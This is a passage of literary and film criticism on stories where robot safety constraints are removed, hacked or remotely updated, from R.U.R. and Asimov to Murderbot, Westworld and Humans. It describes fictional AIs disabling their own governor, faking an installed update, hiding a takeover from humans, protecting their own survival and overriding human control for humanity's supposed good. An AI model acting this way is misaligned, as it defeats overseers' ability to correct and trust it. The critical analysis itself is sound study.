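In the Swedish television series *Real Humans* (2012), about a society that uses humanlike robots called hubots, characters deliberately remove the robots' safety rules. Theme Ontology's *AI safeguards theme*, an entry in a database of story themes, records that a character named Leo disables the "Asimov constraints" of a hubot named Rick so that Rick can better satisfy Therese, the woman he lives with. Two episodes later, a lawyer says Therese and her friend Pilar may have broken the law by switching off the safety protocols of their hubot boyfriends.

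This example fits the second view because a neighbour who worries about Rick has good reason to worry about Therese as well, even though Therese herself is hardly afraid of a change made for her own benefit. The constraints protected everyone Rick might meet. The change gives Therese a partner who suits her better, but her neighbours and visitors share the risk without having been asked. The law in the series also treats the constraints as more than a private matter between owner and robot.

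In *Sunny* (2024), a television series set in a near-future Kyoto, the main threat comes from criminals. Household robots have safeguards against harming people, and the plot centers on the Dark Manual, a black-market guide to hacking the robots, which gangsters want. A gangster who could get past the safeguards would gain a weapon in every house with a robot. As with Rick, the threat depends more on people tampering with particular machines than on one signal sent to all of them.

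### Murderbot and the units that still obey

*All Systems Red* offers the best evidence for the second view, because a free robot and several obedient ones face the same enemy. The narrator, which privately calls itself Murderbot, is a SecUnit, a security guard that a company has made partly from cloned human tissue and rents to survey teams on distant planets. Every SecUnit has a governor module. According to Theme Ontology's description of the television version, this module prevents a SecUnit from harming humans and makes it follow orders, but Murderbot has hacked its own.

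The governor module works by inflicting pain, which Murderbot describes as like "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out" (quoted in *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism*, 2023). Because the module enforces both safety and obedience, anyone who takes it over gets past the safety rule and gains an obedient guard. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) devotes a chapter to governor modules as a way of controlling what an AI may do, and to the problems of programming and placing them. The story is about one of those problems, which is that enemies of a guard's clients can also use the control built into it.

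The module does not reliably protect clients even when nobody has tampered with it. In the first chapter, a large animal bursts out of the ground and mauls a scientist, Dr Bharadwaj. Murderbot rescues her, and as the group prepares to fly off, another scientist gets up to go back for the equipment. Murderbot yells at him to stop. SecUnits must always speak respectfully to clients, even those in mortal danger, so an intact module might have punished Murderbot for shouting.

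Murderbot later finds that an "abort" order was sent during the same rescue, through the feed that controls, or is supposed to control, its governor module. It puts the order down to a glitch. The team eventually learns that outsiders have hacked HubSystem, the computer that runs their habitat, and the order then looks like an attempt to make Murderbot abandon Bharadwaj. An obedient SecUnit might have left her to die, so the scene shows how an enemy could use the module. But the order might also have failed, because Murderbot remarks in *All Systems Red* (Wells, 2017) that emergency instructions take priority even for units with a working governor.

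The outsiders are a rival survey team called GrayCris. Murderbot finds everyone murdered at the habitat of another expedition, DeltFall. Two of DeltFall's SecUnits, which should have protected the expedition, attack Murderbot, and then two more SecUnits arrive. One of the attackers pushes a combat override module into Murderbot's neck. The module begins to upload data that would put Murderbot under the command of whoever controls the others, but Murderbot's clients remove the module just in time.

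Near the end, Murderbot goes to meet three people and four SecUnits from GrayCris. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *All Systems Red*, they try to install another combat module, this time remotely. The attempt fails because of the hacked governor, and they are shocked that Murderbot can still move, having never met a construct with a will of its own.

The hack therefore blocks remote installation, but it did nothing to stop a module that another robot physically inserted, and at DeltFall only Murderbot's human clients saved it. Murderbot also avoids the updates HubSystem sends, partly out of laziness. It tricks HubSystem into registering an update as installed and then puts the package in storage, as SuperSummary also records. If the sender is the danger, it helps to have a machine that the sender cannot reach. In *Patlabor*, the police can fight the infected Labors because a cautious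 mechanic has kept HOS off theirs, and in *I, Robot*, the older robots without a link still try to protect people.

The television series *Murderbot* (2025) keeps the attack at DeltFall and delivers the override in the same way, by hand. Murderbot warns its clients that the module will make it kill them unless they kill it first. When they can't bring themselves to do so, it shoots itself, and they later repair and reboot it. The series adds another alteration at the end, when the company's technicians wipe Murderbot's memory and install a new governor module. They are presumably entitled to do this, since the company owns it. The team has to recover its personality from the data and put it back. GrayCris and the company have different aims, but both try to control the robot by installing a part.

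Wells evidently meant the companies to be frightening. In the Brookfield Institute's interview *Surviving the Corporate Galaxy*, she describes a future in which corporations have taken over a whole sector of the inhabited galaxy for their own purposes.

Murderbot's good behaviour is better evidence than that of the robots in *Day Zero* before their update, because Murderbot's governor could not have stopped it from killing. In the book's opening line, Murderbot says it "could have become a mass murderer" after the hack. It discovered television instead, and in more than 35,000 hours, about four years, it has not killed its clients. The evidence is still imperfect, because Murderbot has a selfish reason to behave. If the company discovered the hack, it would destroy Murderbot's organic parts and break up the rest.

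Murderbot's worst act, however, came before the hack. The SuperSummary study guide says that a software malfunction made it kill 57 miners, and that Murderbot later hacked the module to prevent this from happening again. In the series, Murderbot is not sure whether it killed them. If the study guide's account of the book is right, Murderbot disabled its safety device partly as a safety measure, because it trusted itself more than the company's software.

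The series makes Murderbot's freedom to act without orders more troubling than the second view alone would suggest. A GrayCris agent called Leebeebee, who is not in the book, takes the team hostage and shoots one of them in the knee. Murderbot comes back and kills her at once. Its clients are horrified, and Murderbot reflects that it felt good. A robot with a working governor might have waited for an order, which might never have come. But a viewer who starts to worry about Murderbot here is worrying about the robot's own choices, as the first view would predict. Still, the story supports the idea that, with GrayCris on the planet, the clients are safer with a guard that can disobey than with guards that cannot, even though they can't be certain what that guard will do.

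### When no human sends the update

Neither *I, Robot* nor *Day Zero* has a human villain who sends the update. This is a problem for the view that these stories express a fear of human power, though more so in one story than the other.

The NS-5s in *I, Robot* fit the view as well as Gog does, but VIKI fits it badly because she takes orders from nobody. A defender can reply that a company built her and gave her the link, and that for most of the film Spooner and the audience have reason to fear the head of that company, who turns out to be the wrong suspect. If he had been guilty, the police could have arrested him and given the link to someone better. With VIKI in charge, the company has lost control of its own system, and fear of powerful people does not explain the threat. At most, the view explains why it was reckless to let any one controller command all the robots.

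*Day Zero* fits this view only in part, because its update contains no command. The view covers the later part of the novel, in which the supercomputer CISSUS directs other robots, but the killings in the Reinhart house are better left to the first view. Those killings would fit if the second view were widened to a fear of anyone who can change people's robots from far away, whatever the robots do next, since an unknown sender had the power to unlock every robot at once. But the wider view would drop the idea that obedience is the danger, and nearly every update story would support it.

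The controller there is also a machine. The second view applies to it much as it does to a foreign power or a company, as long as the robots it controls have no say in what they do. The view doesn't explain why such a machine would want to control people, though VIKI says the First Law requires it.

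## Third view: people fear a safety rule applied too far

VIKI takes control in *I, Robot* because she reads the First Law as a duty to humanity and believes it leaves her no choice. On this view, people fear the rule itself. The machine gives safety as much priority as before, but it now protects a different group of people, or restricts people's freedom more in order to protect them. They can hardly accuse it of breaking its promise to keep people safe, since it is still following the rule.

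Two 1947 stories from the American magazine Astounding Science Fiction show this problem. In Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (March), engineers shorten a safety rule because it protects people too much. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (July), robots apply a very similar rule in full. Both arrangements end badly, but neither story contains a remote update, so they are forerunners of the plot rather than full cases of it.

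### Why the engineers shortened the First Law

Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", later collected in *I, Robot* (1950), takes place on an asteroid station called Hyper Base, where physicists are developing a drive for interstellar travel. Whenever a physicist stepped into a weak field of gamma rays, the nearest robot rushed in to drag him out. A person could safely stay in such a field for half an hour, but it often destroyed robots. In the weakest fields the robot succeeded, and work had to stop until the robots were out of the way. In slightly stronger fields the radiation destroyed the robot before it reached him.

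The physicists tried arguing, but the robots replied that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget the time and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out also failed, because the robots rank obedience below human safety.

The strict ranking makes the robots' position hard to refute. A robot interferes whenever p × L is greater than r, where p is the chance that the physicist comes to harm if the robot leaves him alone, L is the size of that harm, and r is the harm the robot does by pulling him out. Pulling a man out of a room barely hurts him, so r is close to zero and almost any risk is enough. Hyper Base had seen only two accidents, neither of them fatal, so p is small, but a small p is still enough for the robot to interfere. The inequality leaves out the ruined experiment and the man's wish to stay where he is.

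So the government had the manufacturer build a dozen robots with only the ban on doing harm. The government insisted on secrecy because many people on Earth opposed robots, and its only answer to them was that the First Law was unbreakable.

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, hears about this only when one of the altered robots goes missing. Her colleague Peter Bogert, a mathematician, challenges her to name one way in which such a robot could hurt anybody. Her answer is the weight that a robot drops above someone and then fails to catch, and it has two steps:

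1. The robot lets go. It knows that it can catch the weight, so letting go will not injure anyone, and the shortened rule allows it.
2. With the weight in the air, the robot changes its mind and does nothing. Gravity is now the cause of the harm, and the shortened rule allows a robot to do nothing.

The person dies, although the robot has broken no rule at either step. The full First Law would have forced it to catch the weight. Bogert calls this an awful stretch of imagination, and it does depend on the robot changing its mind after letting go, since a robot that meant from the start to let the weight land would break even the shortened rule. But one case is enough for Calvin to show that the duty to prevent harm also kept a robot from killing someone in two steps that are each permitted. The engineers were wrong to think they could remove that duty without affecting the ban on doing harm.

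### How Calvin finds the altered robot

The missing robot, Nestor 10, is hiding because Gerald Black, an overworked physicist, insulted it and told it to go lose itself. It obeyed by joining sixty-two ordinary robots of the same model on a cargo ship. (The film *I, Robot* borrows this situation when Sonny hides among identical NS-5s.) All sixty-three deny having worked at the base. Nobody can cancel the order, because Black gave it as urgently as possible and had the most authority over that robot. Calvin therefore needs a test in which a robot with the shortened rule will behave differently from robots with the full rule.

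She first has a weight fall towards a man in a chair, and a beam of force knocks it aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots have to jump forward to save him, even once they know he is in no danger. Nestor 10 could stay in its seat, but it jumps all ten times, as quickly as the others.

Next she makes the pretence deadly by telling the robots that electric cables lie between them and the man and will kill any robot that touches them. The ordinary robots should run to their deaths, since they put human safety above their own, while Nestor 10 should sit still. To Calvin's horror, none of the sixty-three robots moves. When she questions them, they explain that one of them had an idea the night before, though they cannot remember which robot it was. The idea was that a robot killed by the cables would not reach the man, so he would die anyway, and the robot would not be there to help anybody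 else in future.

This is a good argument by the robots' own ranking. If the man will die whether or not the robot runs, human safety gives it no reason to run, and it may protect itself. Calvin concludes that Nestor 10 persuaded the others. Nobody has altered their brains or the wording of their First Law since they left the factory, but after one conversation they sit and watch a weight fall towards a man. That conversation is the closest thing to an update in the story, because it reaches the robots from outside after delivery, though it works only by changing what they think their rule requires.

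For the last test, Calvin keeps the robots apart so that they cannot confer, and she sits in the chair herself. Bogert warns each robot that deadly gamma rays may lie between it and the person in danger. The rays are actually harmless infrared. The ordinary robots can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another, so they stay put. Nestor 10 learned to distinguish the kinds at Hyper Base. It recognises the infrared, assumes for a moment that the others do too, and starts forward to keep up its disguise. Its education, which has nothing to do with the First Law, gives it away.

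Nestor 10 then attacks Calvin, and Black destroys it with a burst of real gamma rays. The attack fits this view poorly, because even the shortened rule forbade it. Calvin thinks that the robot had developed a need to prove itself cleverer than people, and that what remained of the First Law was still holding it back. The attack looks more like the danger in the first view, a machine with a will of its own, than like the dropped weight, where the danger comes from the wording of a rule.

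### From one person to all of humanity

Three years later, Asimov changed the rule in the other direction. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), enormous computers called Machines plan the economy of each of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small failures that should not happen. The steel industry has overproduced, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output at a Spanish mercury mine has dropped. Several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

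Calvin tells him that he has it backwards. A Machine that knows an executive tends to disobey can adjust its answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. If the results are still bad, she says, the Machines intended them. Because the Machines work for everyone and not for any single person, the First Law forbids them to harm humanity. Economic disruption harms humanity, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than the loss of the Machines, so they must protect themselves, which they do by easing their opponents out of positions of influence.

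Self-preservation ranks last in the Three Laws. But once the First Law covers humanity as a whole, and the Machines believe that humanity depends on them, their own survival becomes their first concern. That belief changes their priorities without anyone giving them a new goal or reordering the laws. A computer could sincerely hold the same belief even if the belief were false.

The Machines are much gentler than VIKI. One man loses his factory but gets another job. Calvin says the Machines can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number. They may be able to act with this restraint because they already control the whole economy, whereas VIKI has to take over cities with robots on foot. But the Machines also put themselves beyond human control, and they hide this because the knowledge might hurt people's pride. Byerley responds, "How horrible!" and Calvin replies, "Perhaps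 how wonderful!" The story contains so little physical harm that he can only be horrified by humanity's loss of any say in its future. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say, because economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war had always determined its future.

Asimov came back to the idea in his novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954). The detective Elijah Baley bitterly rewords the First Law to say that a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can find a way to prove that the hurt is for that person's ultimate good. In the 1956 French translation, the hurt must benefit humanity instead of the person, so the translator widened the rule almost thirty years before Asimov named the wider rule.

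The Zeroth Law gets its name in *Robots and Empire* (1985), whose main characters are two robots, Daneel and Giskard. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, traces the reasoning that leads them to it. The robots notice that whoever builds a robot also decides what it understands by "human being". On the planet Solaria, robots accept people as human only if they speak with the local accent, and they attack everyone else. If this counts as an update, it removes most people's protection without changing the wording of the First Law. The robots wonder whether, if people can change the law through its definitions, robots could change it too. The thought nearly paralyses the robot who voices it, and he breaks off in the middle of the word "modify".

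Later, faced with a plot against Earth, Daneel concludes that a Zeroth Law ranks above the First. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, by doing nothing, to let humanity come to harm. Asimov then added an exception to the First Law, so that a robot may not injure a person unless sparing that person would violate the Zeroth Law.

### Who can point to humanity?

Almost as soon as Daneel states the law in *Robots and Empire*, a human roboticist raises the main difficulty, that humanity is an abstraction. The roboticist objects because one can point to a person and see an injury but can't point to humanity. Daneel's companion Giskard has a related worry, which Clarke quotes, that the First Law concerns particular people and certainties, while "your Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities".

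The robots can answer half of the roboticist's objection. Giskard can read minds, and if a robot can sense the hum of mental activity from everyone on Earth, it might one day sense the hum of the whole galaxy. Humanity would then be something it could point to. But the robot still wouldn't know what a given action will do to humanity in two hundred years.

Giskard's worry also needs a correction. Clarke points out that harm to individuals involves probabilities too, which Asimov ignores for the moment. The robots at Hyper Base were already acting on the chance that a man would lose track of time. Harm to humanity is much harder to predict, but the difference is one of degree. Suppose a robot puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1.0 per cent if it leaves people free and 0.9 per cent if it locks them in, and either figure could be wrong by half a point. The robot doesn't know which option is safer.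 If it strictly ranks humanity first, it will still lock people in because of the 0.1-point gap, without ever comparing the bruises and broken arms, the only harm in the example that anyone can observe.

Giskard has to act despite this uncertainty. One of the conspirators wants to make Earth's crust so radioactive that it will soon kill everyone there. Another prefers a slow increase, which would give people time to leave and settle other worlds. Giskard stops the quick version and allows the slow one, because he believes that humanity will be better off spread across the galaxy. Billions of people will lose their planet because of a forecast he cannot be sure is right, and the doubt destroys his brain. In a later novel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that in practice the robots could never decide what counted as an injury to humanity. VIKI reasons much as Giskard does, but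 she does not break down when she acts on a guess.

### "With Folded Hands"

Williamson's robots never widen their rule. They apply it to one person at a time, and that turns out to be enough.

Underhill sells household robots in a small town and is behind with his bills. Walking home, he finds a new shop full of small black machines called humanoids, with their motto on the window, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." A humanoid greets him by name and offers a free trial. At the back of the building, another one, fresh from its crate, also knows his name. The humanoids share what they know because a single installation on a distant planet, Wing IV, runs all of them.

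The opening pages of the Astounding Science Fiction story also show what Underhill stands to lose. His old household robot is so stupid that he has to repeat his orders slowly and at the right pitch, but it stops when he says "stop". That evening he takes a hammer and nails from his workshop and mends a screen door because he likes using his hands.

Within days the humanoids have replaced the town's police officers and bank clerks and put Underhill out of business. They watch everything people do and forbid whatever might be dangerous. This includes anything exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a volume containing this story and its sequel. They also forbid suicide, and they operate on the brain of anyone who resists or is unhappy. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the humanoids and Asimov's robots, adds that the surgery removes even the memory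 of having rebelled.

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids. Decades earlier, he discovered a new physical force, and other people used it in a war that ruined his planet. He built the humanoids to keep people from doing this again, and he made sure that no one could use them for personal ends. Now he is hiding from them. He and Underhill aim a beam at Wing IV to destroy the centre, but the attack fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up contented and with no memory of his past. Underhill rides home with his hands folded, because there is nothing left to do.

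Troynovant finds it striking that Asimov's laws and Williamson's motto make the same basic points but lead to such different worlds. Part of the explanation is that the humanoids behave as if guarding came before obeying, as it does in Asimov's laws, although the motto lists obeying first. Underhill can't order them away, just as the physicists couldn't order the robots out of the gamma rays. Hyper Base had the same problem on a small scale, but its physicists could ask the manufacturer for another kind of robot.

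The surgery also fits the inequality from Hyper Base. A robot interferes when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the harm it does. The humanoids don't seem to count the loss of someone's will as harm, so long as the patient is happy afterwards. With r at zero, even the smallest risk justifies an operation. A rule that counted lost freedom as harm would restrain them, but someone would then have to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of freedom, a question Sledge's motto was meant to settle.

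*The Humanoids* (Monsen, 2007), a review on the Libertarian Futurist Society's website, describes robots that stifle freedom and suppress joy out of pure concern. A libertarian reviewer would probably notice the loss of freedom first, but the tagline that the magazine printed under the title makes much the same point, calling it good to serve and obey mankind but destructive to protect it.

### Rules that nobody can change

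In "With Folded Hands", human safety always comes first, and the danger is that no instruction can change that rule. The humanoids would be ideal for a remote update, since one correction on Wing IV would reach every humanoid on every planet. Sledge himself made this impossible because he was afraid of how people would use it.

Sledge shares the fear behind the second view. He had watched other people turn his discovery into a weapon, so he built machines that no company, government or criminal could take over, which also left him unable to change them. In *Day Zero* and *Alien: Romulus*, the rule is too easy to change, and one transmission or one module is enough. Making it harder to change would have helped both families but made Sledge's position worse. A security check alone can confirm who is making a change but not whether the change is a repair or an attack, so the outcome depends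 on whom people trust with access.

In both *I, Robot* and Williamson's story, one central machine controls the robots. *I, Robot* ends happily because Spooner can reach the machine, while Sledge has to attack his from another planet.

The Australian information systems specialist Roger Clarke discussed this problem in a two-part article for engineers, published in December 1993 and January 1994. He treats Asimov's stories as thought experiments about a design, and asks whether rules could give people reliable control over partly independent machines. He argues that values change, so a later society may have robots that hold the values of an earlier one. If machines are to have values, people need a way to change them. He expects this to be hard, because a machine's values are seldom written down in one place that an engineer could replace, and their effects are scattered throughout the system.

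Clarke is just as worried about changes that nobody should make. He thinks the dropped weight shows how risky it is to install part of a rule, and how much people need ways to check which rules a robot actually has. He also works out which extra laws Asimov's robots would need to behave as they do in the stories. One, ranked above all the others, forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions. Another makes robots obey a supervising robot, but it ranks below the duty to obey people, which itself ranks below the ban on harming them. So even with Clarke's additions, a central machine could not simply order an ordinary robot to hurt someone. It would have to change the robot's rules or its idea of harm.

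He is less reliable on "The Evitable Conflict". He says the Machines make deliberate errors so that people will think them fallible and believe that humans still have a role. In Asimov's text, Calvin says the Machines make these errors so that particular opponents lose their jobs.

Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories disprove the idea Asimov began with, that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. That goes further than his evidence, because Asimov needed the laws to fail in interesting ways to make his stories work, and Clarke himself calls the laws a literary device. The stories do show that these rules leave the hardest decisions to the robot's judgement about what harm is, who is human and how much risk is too much.

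Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, blame the relationship between people and robots more than the wording of the laws. Robin Murphy works on rescue robots, and David Woods studies how people and machines work together. They read the stories as showing how poorly people and robots cooperate when something unexpected happens. They argue that no designer can guarantee that a robot will act correctly and in time in every situation, and that there are always trade-offs. Their alternative laws begin with a duty on people not to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets high standards of safety and ethics. They also want a robot to be able to hand control over smoothly to somebody else. The humanoids fall far short of both requirements, because Sledge released them without any way to correct a mistake and they never give back control.

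### Is this only a machine choosing for itself?

Someone who holds the first view might say that this one adds nothing to it, because a machine has to interpret a rule before it can follow it. VIKI decided that "a human being" meant humanity, and a machine that decides what its orders mean is choosing for itself, even if it claims to be obeying.

The objection doesn't work for the humanoids, because they don't reinterpret anything and do what the sign on the window promises. They choose their actions, as any capable servant must, but their goal is exactly the one Sledge gave them. One way to test this is to imagine a person in the machine's place. If a conscientious human guardian with the same instructions and unlimited time would also take away the hammer and lock the workshop, the problem is in the instructions.

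In a 1991 interview, Williamson traced the feeling in the story to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was so frightened of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too long. He felt trapped by people he could not hate, because he loved them. He made this connection only long after writing the story, and said that at the time he also had in mind the atomic bomb and the many ways in which people are inferior to machines. The interview shows that a person can fear being overprotected with no machine involved, but it does not prove that the story is about protection rather than technology.

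The Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" are a harder case. They reach their conclusion by reasoning and hide it, but people gave them the job of running the economy for everybody, and a rule that covers one person at a time is little use for that. Calvin presents the wider rule as a result of this work rather than a choice the Machines made.

The objection holds for *Robots and Empire*, where the robots choose their goal as well as the means to it. Nobody asked Daneel and Giskard to look after humanity as a whole or programmed the Zeroth Law into them. They arrive at the law by asking whether robots may change their own laws, then conclude that choosing between groups of people is not enough and that they "must be able to shape" them.

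VIKI is closer to Daneel than to the humanoids, since her makers gave her a rule about individual people and she replaced it with a different one. Spooner cannot win the argument by exposing a selfish motive, because the film never shows that she has one. He would have to say how much danger people may choose to live with, which the First Law does not address.

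## Fourth view: the stories are about servants and masters

The Three Laws protect people from the robot and also keep it working for them. On this view, the safety constraint stands for the bonds of a slave or servant, and stories about its removal express the owners' fear of a revenge they suspect they deserve. People who hold the first view also worry about what an unrestrained robot will do, but they need not suppose it has a grievance. On the fourth view it does have one, and its violence is a response to what its owners have done.

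The word "robot" supports this reading. *Inventing Roboti* (Čapek and Čapek, 2022) gives the playwright Karel Čapek's own account of how he came to use it. He had an idea for a play about artificial workers and thought of calling them *Laboři*, but found the name too literal. His brother Josef told him to call them *Roboti*. The Czech word *robota* means forced labour. For centuries, until 1848, it was the unpaid work that peasants in Bohemia owed their lords.

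### A change to the robots in *R.U.R.*

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) is set in an island factory, run by Harry Domin, that makes workers out of artificial flesh and ships them all over the world. Helena Glory comes to investigate how the company treats the robots, and she stays and marries Domin. *From R.U.R. to Westworld* (Poynton, 2023) describes her as an activist.

Some robots resist before anybody alters them. They drop whatever they are holding, stand still and grind their teeth, and the company then destroys them in a stamping mill. The managers call this "robot's cramp". Domin blames a manufacturing flaw, while Helena says it is a soul. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) is closer to Helena's view and treats the cramp as a possible early form of consciousness. Domin's diagnosis has a real counterpart. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, claimed that slaves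 ran away because of a disease he called "drapetomania", an explanation that let owners ignore the slaves' reasons for leaving.

According to 3Ai's *Celebrating 100 years of the ‘robot’* (2021), the company also gives the robots the ability to suffer, to reduce accidents.

The decisive change comes out only in the third act of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, when robots have surrounded the house. Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, confesses that three years earlier he secretly began to make some robots differently, chiefly by altering what he calls their irritability. Helena admits that she had asked him to give the robots souls, because she thought that if they were a little more human they would understand people better and could not hate them. Domin replies that "nobody can hate man more than man."

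So the plot of the first robot play already depends on a change that somebody made after the design was settled, without telling the people in charge. But the play is only a forerunner of the update plot. Gall altered new robots in the factory, not the ones already in service, and the robots had no built-in rule against harming people, since governments had been buying them as soldiers.

Busman, who keeps the accounts, thinks Gall's confession is irrelevant. Gall changed a few hundred robots, which Busman calculates is one in a million. He blames the number of robots, and says demand determined it. In *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, Alexander (2026) draws a similar lesson from the play, that the risk of automation comes from the aggregate and is easy to miss.

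Busman's arithmetic leaves out how the revolt spreads. Radius, who leads it, is one of Gall's altered robots, and the others get their orders in print. The mail boat brings bales of leaflets that command robots throughout the world to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work. The orders are "to be carried out as soon as received". A few hundred robots with wills of their own are plenty if several hundred million others do as they are told. On this reading Gall's change frees a handful of robots, who then command the rest, and the leaflet is the closest thing in the play to a remote update. (Gall himself thinks that the robots in general have come to hate people, in which case they may not have needed orders.)

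It is less clear that Radius wants revenge. He tells Helena that he will not work for people, because robots make everything and people only give commands. When she offers him a life in which nobody would command him, he answers that he wants to be lord of humans. Kinyon explains Radius using the German philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master needs another mind to recognise him as master. Radius has everybody killed, which leaves nobody to recognise him.

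The robots spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. Radius at once tells him, "You will serve us!" Later Alquist asks why they destroyed everyone else, and Radius says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human. "Read history," he adds. (Kinyon notes that Paul Selver's English translation cut another robot leader, Damon, and gave Radius some of his lines.) Domin had dreamed of turning mankind into an aristocracy fed by "millions of mechanical slaves", and the robots want the same arrangement with themselves as the masters. This fits the fourth view, though the owners have something worse to fear than a punishment that might end, because Radius means to keep the position Domin had.

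### What scholars make of the robot as slave

Kanta Dihal, whose work with Stephen Cave is described under the first view, argues in *Enslaved Minds* (2020) that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved it did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. A machine that supplies only muscle does not raise this moral problem, but a machine with a mind does. If human slaves were right to rebel, an intelligent machine might be too.

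She tests this on *R.U.R.*, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, which treat revolt quite differently. In *Blade Runner*, manufactured workers called replicants live for only four years. One of them, Roy Batty, kills the man who designed him but saves the policeman who has been hunting him, after telling him that to be a slave is to live in fear. In Walton's trilogy, the goddess Athena founds a city on the plan of Plato's *Republic* and brings in robots to do the heavy work. Socrates questions the robots, discovers that they can think, and forces the city to debate whether it has been keeping slaves, so they have a good case without massacring anyone.

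Despina Kakoudaki's *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014) covers a longer tradition, from *Frankenstein* and *Metropolis* (1927) to *I, Robot*. She finds that enslavement recurs in stories about artificial people, as do artificial birth and the mechanical body. In her account, such characters let audiences think about who counts as a person, a status that real people have had to fight for in law and politics.

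Jennifer Rhee, in *The Robotic Imaginary* (2018), focuses more on labour than on slavery. She considers robots and artificial intelligence alongside work that societies undervalue, such as care and housework. Her examples include *The Stepford Wives*, in which husbands replace their wives with docile copies, the film *Her*, and Kismet, a laboratory robot whose face mimics emotion. She argues that making machines seem human goes together with treating some humans as less than human. Her approach fits a nannybot like Pounce in *Day Zero* better than a comparison with plantation slavery does, because his job is to love a child for as long as the family has a use for him.

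Gregory Jerome Hampton comes closest to the fourth view. *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, reports his claim that the uprising story is more about anxieties over slavery than about robots. In *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015), which covers works from *Metropolis* to Janelle Monáe's songs, he also argues that the language that once made slavery acceptable to Americans is being used again to sell household robots.

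One startling example of that language is a 1957 text which promised that by 1965 "slavery will be back! We'll all have personal slaves again". An article in The Conversation quotes it as a 1950s advert, but it is the opening of a piece in *Mechanix Illustrated* by Otto Binder, who had published a sympathetic robot story called "I, Robot" in 1939. The article also explains that such promises make people uneasy because buyers believe a thinking being will want to be free, so the better a thinking servant gets, the more they expect it to rebel.

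### *Westworld* and *Humans*

The television series *Westworld* (2016) gives the androids of the 1973 film a motive. Guests at a Wild West park shoot and rape its robot "hosts", who cannot seriously hurt the guests. Technicians then repair the hosts and wipe their memories. Robert Ford, the park's co-founder, gives some hosts an update called the reveries, which is meant to make their gestures more lifelike by letting them draw on old memories that the wipes hid but did not destroy.

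In the first episode a host called Peter Abernathy breaks down and threatens Ford with revenge in lines from Shakespeare, which Ford recognises as left over from a part Abernathy used to play. By the end of the season Dolores, the oldest host in the park, has remembered enough to shoot Ford at a gala, and other hosts open fire on the guests. Hardly any story fits the fourth view better, because the hosts are no longer constrained and the people they shoot at are their customers and owners.

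Two details complicate the Westworld example. Ford makes the update on the company's own premises, so it is barely remote. He also plans the gala as his last story, so it is unclear how much of the decision to shoot him is Dolores's own. Another host, Maeve, learns that somebody wrote her escape from the park into her program. She then gets off the train out and goes back for her daughter, which seems to be the first decision she makes for herself.

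*Humans* (2015 to 2018), the English-language version of the Swedish series *Real Humans*, fully fits the remote-update story. Its household robots, called synths, have blocks against harming people, and only a few are conscious. In the second series Niska, a conscious synth, sends out code that wakes scattered others. One of the first is Hester, who has worked in a chemical plant and soon starts killing. At the end of that series, a young woman named Mattie releases the code in full to save a synth called Mia, and every synth wakes at once. The third series calls this event Day Zero, a name Cargill's novel used three years later. More than a hundred thousand people die, mostly in accidents, because synths were driving vehicles and running machines when they woke.

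Most of the woken synths want to be left alone. The violence that follows comes as much from people as from synths, and the synths end up in guarded compounds. The series may express a fear of deserved revenge, but it also suggests that this fear does more damage than the revenge.

The two updates have different implications for whether the humans deserve what happens to them. The hosts in *Westworld* seem to suffer each time a guest attacks them, so guests have already wronged them before the update lets them remember it. An ordinary synth in *Humans* feels nothing before the code arrives, as far as anyone can tell, so nobody wronged it by making it wash up. The update creates a person who could resent that work, and its owner then does wrong by expecting it to carry on.

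### Spooner, Sonny and race

*I, Robot* complicates the comparison with slavery because its hero is Black and its servants are pale. Brayton argues that the film presents the NS-5s as white through their complexion, their Midwestern accents and, in Sonny's case, blue eyes. The film reverses a familiar scene when Spooner, a Black policeman whose prejudice Brayton calls "robophobia", chases an innocent pale servant because he assumes it has stolen a purse.

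The robots are threatening as well as servile. *Ruse of the Machines*, a review of the film in New York Press, compares the rows of robots that attack Spooner on the road to a "high-tech lynch mob". Brayton likens the same attack to what Black American drivers risk from the police. He also thinks VIKI sounds like a colonial ruler when she says that people are like children and that she must save them from themselves.

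Asimov's own stories used the vocabulary of American slavery more directly. In "Little Lost Robot", as Brayton points out, Susan Calvin calls the robots "boy" and they call her "master". Nestor 10 has come to resent human orders, and his attack on Calvin makes much more sense as the anger of a servant insulted too many times than as a safety rule applied too far.

Sonny's role is to free the other robots. He dreams that robots are slaves to logic and that a man on a hill comes to free them, and he tells Spooner that the man is Spooner. In the last shot, though, Sonny is the one on the hill. Shapiro views the bond between Sonny and Spooner favorably, as a friendship across race and species that Sonny seals with a wink. Brayton is more suspicious, and thinks the film uses a Black man to free a white-looking robot and vouch for its innocence, then gives more weight to the robot's destiny than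 to the man's recovery. The switch from Spooner to Sonny on the hill supports Brayton's reading.

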